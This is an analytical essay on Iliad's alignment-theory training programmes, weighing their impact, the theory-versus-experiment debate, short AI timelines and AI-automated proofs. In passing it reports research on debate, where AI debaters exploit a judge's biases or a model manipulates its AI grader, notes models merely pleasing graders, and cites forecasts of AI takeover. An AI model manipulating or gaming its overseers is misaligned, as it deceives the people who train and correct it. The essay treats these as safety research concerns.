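The Iliad Fellowship is harder to get into. Iliad told one applicant that admission is difficult without substantial mathematical research experience or a good showing in the Intensive, though the fellowship doesn't require a doctorate. Fellows spend about three months on a research project with a mentor. Those in the autumn cohort were to receive $6,000 a month for travel and housing, and could attend Intensive lectures in the same building. Iliad has also started having fellows teach, which eases its staff shortage but takes time from their research.

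The first fellows worked from June to August 2026, and Iliad didn't decide what they should deliver until later in the programme. A second cohort was due to start in September. By the time the first cohort ended, Iliad had opened applications for three more, lasting 11 to 14 weeks and starting in October, November and December. Iliad (2026) justified these three cohorts by short timelines and by the number and quality of its applicants. On that view, waiting a year to see how the first fellows do would be a serious delay. But the expansion can't be evidence that the first cohort succeeded, because Iliad committed to it before anyone could know.

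Iliad doesn't appear to have published a list of its fellows' papers or its alumni's jobs, partly because the autumn Fellowship was not due to end until 4 December 2026. Some evaluation may be coming, since Principles of Intelligence sought someone to manage and evaluate the summer Fellowship, and Iliad wanted its new Fellowship Director to follow up with alumni.

Similar programmes have published more about their results. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at least 7 out of 10, and that participants needed more structured support afterwards. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, a notice for a competing fellowship, lists Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus among the organisations its alumni have gone to. Mentors may rate projects they supervised generously, and a list of employers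 leaves out people who found no job in the field. Even so, either kind of information about Iliad's fellows would be more useful than the number of fellowship places.

### New research groups

Iliad hopes to extend the Fellowship for some fellows and then help them start research groups similar to Timaeus and to Simplex, which uses computational mechanics to study neural networks. Both groups are older than Iliad, so neither is a result of this plan. In June 2026, Iliad was recruiting someone to manage its relationships with the research organizations it incubates, but it did not name any of them.

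*Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that people from Timaeus, one of the models, and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had already formed Sequent, a nonprofit that will pursue several under-resourced ideas for making superintelligent systems safe. Murfet was still listed as Timaeus's head of research that summer. If this is typical, a small theoretical group may matter as much for the people it trains as for its own results, and Iliad would need to track those people for years to know what its incubation had achieved.

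Iliad's efforts to automate research include a project called the "Textbook from the Future". The name probably alludes to Yudkowsky's image of a textbook sent back from a century in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. Iliad has said little about how its version will work. It advertised for a chief technology officer to run the project and for researchers to write for both the Textbook and the course. Automation could greatly change Iliad's need for people. If AI systems can do most of the proving, the scarce skill may be deciding what is worth proving, and a long apprenticeship might teach that better than a month of lectures.

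### What recruits would otherwise have done

The numbers of applicants, places and papers measure how active Iliad is, but its effect is the difference between what its recruits do now and what they would have done without it. The figures needed to calculate this are not known for Iliad, but suppose 100 people take the Intensive and 20 go on to work in alignment, 15 of whom would have entered the field anyway. Iliad then added five researchers, and perhaps brought the other 15 in sooner or trained them better. If the five would otherwise have done valuable work elsewhere, the gain is smaller.

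Some recruits would probably have found another way into the field. Levine directs mathematicians to the Intensive and also to ARENA, MATS and SPAR, another mentoring programme. Universities have also begun to teach the subject, with related courses at Cornell, Harvard and Toronto.

Interest among established academics is also high. The UK AI Security Institute launched its alignment fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, two months after Iliad started. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the 60 funded projects, which will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Another, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, tests a training method meant to make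 it easier to predict which solution a network will reach. Iliad can't have created all this interest and may have had little to do with most of it.

The same figures could also support Iliad's approach. The Alignment Project turned away more than nine in ten applicants, so there may be many capable people whom existing funders don't reach. People with a finished research proposal can apply for a grant, but a mathematician who has just become curious about alignment can't write a proposal yet. A month-long course is most likely to make a difference for that mathematician, and probably makes less difference for someone who already has an offer from MATS.

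Iliad's published course materials may also reach people who never apply to it. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto in autumn 2026 with up to 60 students, lists the Iliad curriculum as the first of its two suggested readings. The course covers many of the same topics, including the theory of deep learning, scalable oversight and mathematical models of agency. The listing is weak evidence that anyone read the curriculum. But reaching students this way costs Iliad almost nothing per student, and the listing suggests that at least one mathematics professor considered the materials worth recommending within months of their release.

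Iliad could measure its effect better than it has. With hundreds of applicants per cohort, it could compare the last people it admitted with the first it rejected, who should be similar in ability and motivation, by asking both groups a year later what they were working on. Iliad turned away only 24 people from the April cohort, too few for this comparison. Rejected applicants can also reapply to the next cohort, so many of the comparison group might end up taking the course. Iliad would therefore have to record who was near the admissions cutoff each time and group them by the first decision they received.

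## Is theory-first alignment too slow, or too far from experiments?

Alignment researchers argued about both criticisms in December 2024, a few months after the first ILIAD conference. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who drops his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, they work on problems where progress is easy and avoid the ones that might determine whether humanity survives.

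He explained this mainly by selection. Suppose Alice spends a few months studying how to find out what an AI knows but doesn't report, while Bob studies how to make AI safe through debate. Alice correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob gets some modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, though nobody can easily measure whether he has brought a safe superintelligence any closer. After this happens enough times, most of the people left in the field are those who, like Bob, had modest results to show.

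Wentworth thought physicists could often make progress on the hard problems, and had in mind "the sort of crowd at the ILIAD conference". He faulted recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which belong to a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, because they mostly attract ordinary science undergraduates. He thought alignment needed people with roughly the skills of a "physics postdoc", with or without the doctorate, and wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He had tried training people himself and found no substitute for years of technical study.

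A commenter involved in ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, replied that recruiting for raw ability had already failed once, at a symposium the commenter had organized for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris. By the commenter's account, the people who later succeeded in the field were motivated, careful reasoners who had read about the subject beforehand and were willing to share their work online, rather than the top students.

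This is weak evidence against Wentworth. Everyone the commenter targeted was very able, so small differences in ability could hardly explain who succeeded. They were also students, while Wentworth wanted people with years more training. But the point about motivation is relevant to Iliad, which says it selects on estimated mathematical strength.

The commenter also mentioned Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who spent time at OpenAI and, in the commenter's view, mostly applied techniques he already knew. Theorists too can choose problems to suit the skills they have. An algebraic geometer, for example, may take up singular learning theory because it is the part of alignment that needs algebraic geometry, whether or not that part most needs work.

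Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but didn't want the conference to be used as a weapon in a "culture war". He defended several kinds of empirical work in *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Shortform*, a page of his short posts. He was excited by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into interpretable features, and thought research on debate was vitally important. He also thought that demonstrations of alarming behaviour in AI systems probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do, and that anyone who wants a theory of deep learning will need the results of ordinary machine-learning experiments.

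He still considered mathematical research neglected and possibly crucial, but he accepted that in many scenarios theory arrives too late or can't produce what is needed, while more ordinary methods work. Vanessa Kosoy replied that the question is where one more researcher would add most. She considers empirical work valuable, but many more people already do it, so she would have the next researcher work on theory. Her argument requires theory to have a reasonable chance of working, but not to be more promising than empirical work overall.

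### Theories in contact with networks

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, objected that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, hacks and intuition. He expected progress in alignment to come the same way, and doubted that abstract work on decision theory or elaborate proofs would solve the problem. He preferred that researchers start with an idea that might still work on superhuman systems and then test it on an existing model.

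Some theorists accept that standard. Adam Shai, who co-founded Simplex, set himself a similar one in a comment that Gietelink Oldenziel reposted. Shai wrote that people who disagree with the mainstream have to show that they can do better, and that turning an idea into an experiment is one of the main ways to check it. He added that without experiments it is easy to fool oneself with "philosophically beautiful ideas".

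Simplex's best-known experiment tests a prediction from computational mechanics. Suppose an observer watches the source that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a coin flip, without knowing where in the cycle it starts. If the first symbol is a 1, the probability is 2/3 that it came from the fixed step and 1/3 that it came from the coin, because the fixed step always produces a 1 and the coin does so half the time. The next symbol will therefore be a coin flip with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If that symbol is also a 1, it must have come from the coin, so the one after it will be a 0.

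At each moment, the observer's beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some noisier sources, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. If a network trained only to predict the next symbol has learned to track these beliefs, the same shape should appear somewhere in its internal activity.

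In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen, Teixeira, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues looked for the fractal in a small transformer trained on a source with three hidden states and three symbols. Because they had chosen the source, they could calculate the beliefs of an ideal observer. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activity to those beliefs, and the map recovered the fractal.

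A second source, with five hidden states, emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The second bit is a fair coin flip whatever the first one was, so a network that only had to predict the next symbol could discard the first bit at that point. But the first bit is needed one step later, to predict the third. The researchers found that the network kept different beliefs about the hidden state distinct even when they gave the same next-symbol prediction, with the information spread over several layers. This is a success for the theory, because it predicted structure that the immediate task didn't require.

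Researchers can't repeat this experiment on a chatbot, because nobody knows the hidden states of the process that produces human text, so there is no way to calculate the right answer for comparison. The experiment also examines a network's beliefs about what comes next, whereas alignment is mostly about its aims.

Timaeus has moved from small systems toward larger ones. In its launch announcement, it planned to start with systems small enough to show definitively that learning happens in distinct transitions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2024) then estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Changes in the coefficient divided training into stages, and the model's behaviour and internal structure also changed from one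 stage to the next.

*Patterning* goes from observing these changes to causing them. By giving some training data more weight, the researchers sped up or delayed a small language model's development of a circuit for continuing sequences that appeared earlier in the same text. They also trained networks to check whether brackets balance, a task that more than one algorithm can solve perfectly on the training data. A network might only check that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and so wrongly accept ")(". By changing the data, the researchers could influence which algorithm a network learned. If this worked for a large assistant, developers might steer it away from merely pleasing its graders.

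In October 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel compared the two groups in *Simplex vs Timaeus*, because people often asked him how they differ. Both treat alignment as a problem for fundamental science, and each builds on a mathematical framework that an older scientist developed for other purposes. The experiments suggest that they differ in practice, with Simplex studying what a trained network represents and Timaeus studying how training produced the network and how to change the result.

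Neither group appears to have changed how any company makes a deployed model safe. Sequent, whose founders include Hoogland and Murfet, said in 2026 that no theoretical alignment nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. The founders were arguing for a bigger organization, so they had reason to stress the shortcomings of small ones, but they were also describing their own record, which they knew well. In the same announcement, Sequent credited Timaeus with practical applications at "billion-parameter scale", which is far larger than 3 million parameters but not yet the scale of the leading models.

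Debate, which also began as theory, has come closer to use. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held that March, reports two experimental results on it. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can make it harder for a model to manipulate the AI judge that grades it during training. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. The idealized proofs assume a judge who reliably checks the last remaining step, so Voudouris's result gives theorists a specific assumption to repair.

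At the same meeting, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals are still disconnected from how developers train and deploy models. He thought theory was most useful when it addresses something practitioners care about, makes testable predictions, offers a concrete solution and accounts for computing costs and engineering effort. Simplex's experiment makes a testable prediction but offers no solution yet. *Patterning* offers the start of one, though a company would want to know what it would cost on a model thousands of times larger. Most agent foundations research would meet few of Shah's criteria, partly because it studies agents that nobody can test.

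Sequent's founders want to prove that a training method would be safe under certain assumptions about learning, and then change real training until those assumptions come as close as possible to holding. They don't expect to prove that a neural network itself is safe. Oversight methods such as debate might show what behaviour to aim for, but a debate with a safe equilibrium is useless if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. Learning theory would help with this problem, and Timaeus's work might show when to intervene in training.

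Some critics of both groups think closeness to experiments isn't always a virtue. In the replies to Gietelink Oldenziel's 2024 post, TsviBT objected that singular learning theory and most interpretability study a mind at too low a level, like explaining arithmetic through a calculator's transistors. Shai answered that the low level matters for safety too, since an AI that understood it better than people do could exploit that advantage. TsviBT thought such an AI would find something to exploit anyway, so researchers should learn how to build one that doesn't want to.

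Wentworth's *The Plan* also argues against relying on trial and error. His examples are that a company measuring the wrong thing won't become profitable however many website changes it tests, and that improving gliders won't get anyone to the moon. But he also expects engineering to be central to progress, because scientists have often discovered what they didn't understand by trying to build things and failing. Even by his reasoning, theorists should want far more contact with working systems than Aschenbrenner saw in 2023.

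### Months of training and short timelines

A student who takes the Intensive and then the Fellowship spends about four months in training. The last of Iliad's 2026 fellowships began on 1 December and will end on 5 March 2027. In September 2026, Gietelink Oldenziel published *Superintelligence this Christmas*, in which he thought it plausible that AI was already improving itself rapidly and that superintelligence might arrive by Christmas if companies kept racing. In that case, it would arrive before the December fellows finished their training.

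He presented this as a possibility and noted that it was much faster than other forecasts. An organization can reasonably prepare for several futures at once, including ones its director thinks less likely. Iliad's fellowships are useless if superintelligence arrives within weeks, so the case for them depends on the futures in which it takes longer.

Longer training matters more the sooner superintelligence arrives. Suppose a new theorist needs 18 months to produce anything useful and a new experimenter needs six. If superintelligence is ten years away, the theorist has 8.5 productive years and the experimenter has 9.5, which is almost the same. If it is two years away, the theorist has six productive months and the experimenter has 18, which is three times as long. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to start training people at once, as Iliad concludes, but they are also a reason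 to train them for work that takes less time to learn.

Several forecasts are close to the second case. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Alignment Journal, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. But the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical that AI's ability to improve itself will cause a sudden takeoff.

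Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A pause would give slow research more time, so the value of training theorists depends partly on politics. Theorists could also affect the politics. Sequent chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that its researchers would be free to publicize the obstacles to alignment if obstacles are all they find ("we might need to yell"). A proof that a popular safety method can't work would be useful even if nobody had time to invent a better one.

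### When AI does the proofs

Theorists mainly answer the charge of slowness by saying that AI now does much of the mathematics. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how Resolution (formerly Sequent) formalized Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. Formalizing a theorem means writing its proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Hironaka's theorem lets mathematicians change coordinates until a complicated function looks like a simple product of powers in each small region, and Watanabe's singular learning theory depends on it.

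One researcher used AI agents to help write two plans, a short one for people to read and a 112-page one that divided the proof into small steps. A coordinating agent then ran other agents that did the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the work was on track. After about a week they had produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000. The same money would cover seven and a half three-month stipends at the $6,000 a month that Iliad's autumn fellows receive.

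Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964, and the agents closely followed the existing literature. Resolution can now build on a computer-checked library, which it has already used to extend parts of singular learning theory. It next hopes to better understand how to sample a network's parameters, a step that *Patterning* and similar methods rely on.

AI systems are also proving new theorems rapidly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

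Speeding up theory may not make it arrive in time, because the same AI systems also speed up AI development. Suppose that, at the old pace, theorists needed another 20 years and superintelligence was four years away. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the theory takes four years and superintelligence takes less than ten months. To finish first, theorists would need a speed-up more than five times as large as the AI companies'. Patel changed his mind about AI research partly because of AI's progress in fields where results are easy to verify, and mathematics is the clearest example of such a field.

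Whether alignment theory can get the larger speed-up depends on how much of it consists of clearly stated problems. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so somebody had already stated every problem on the list. Alignment theory has some such problems, such as how long FairBot must be allowed to search for a proof. The Alignment Research Center's work has also produced conjectures in complexity theory that outsiders, or their AI systems, could settle. But researchers cannot prove that they have defined "agent" or "goal" correctly, and the search for True Names is mostly a search for definitions.

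Sequent makes the same distinction. Its founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and think that the best human researchers still judge better than AI which theorems to prove. They still expect theory to make automation safer, because an idea that holds up under both proof and experiment is less likely to be a mistake than one tested only by experiment. They call a proof "worth a thousand experiments", which is generous, since they also admit that their proofs will be about simplified models and will still need testing.

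Automated research could also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK AI Security Institute warned that well-intentioned AI agents can produce plausible but wrong research, and that their errors are correlated. If five agents each overlook a problem 10% of the time, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as one in ten if they share a blind spot. Lean removes this danger for the steps of a proof, but it doesn't help if the agents proved the wrong theorem.

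Mathematicians have complained about a similar problem in their own field. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were the first signatories of a letter arguing that AI companies rush out solutions without explaining the new ideas in them. The letter seems to have been prompted by OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the letter but thinks the profession has neglected ideas and students too. A correct proof that nobody understands is still a mathematical result, but it may be much less useful for alignment, because engineers need to know which assumptions matter before they rely on the proof in training.

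One of Iliad's own fellows came to see definitions as the hard part. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) tried to explain how gradient descent produces circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. The fellow pictured circuits as competing to survive training, and thought the remaining task was to formalize where one circuit ends and another begins. That task came to look like the main problem, because the theory's predictions changed with the exact definition of a circuit. The project is still under way, and the essay proposes no finished definition. But without one, even an AI system that could prove anything about circuits would have been little help to the fellow.

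Mathematicians with good judgment therefore probably become more useful as AI takes over the proofs. One researcher who understood the foundations of singular learning theory could direct AI to do in a week what would once have taken a team years. This is a reason for Iliad to focus on mentoring a few researchers well rather than teaching the hundreds of students a year it hopes to reach. Students could still use the Intensive to find out whether they have the interest and judgment for such research, but exercises in proving known results would be a poor test.

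The shortage may then be of mentors. Sequent's founders write that researchers acquire judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years, but don't currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring. They concede that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers just when new ideas are becoming more valuable. Iliad takes on people at that stage and has to find them mentors among the same few experienced theorists Sequent is trying to hire.
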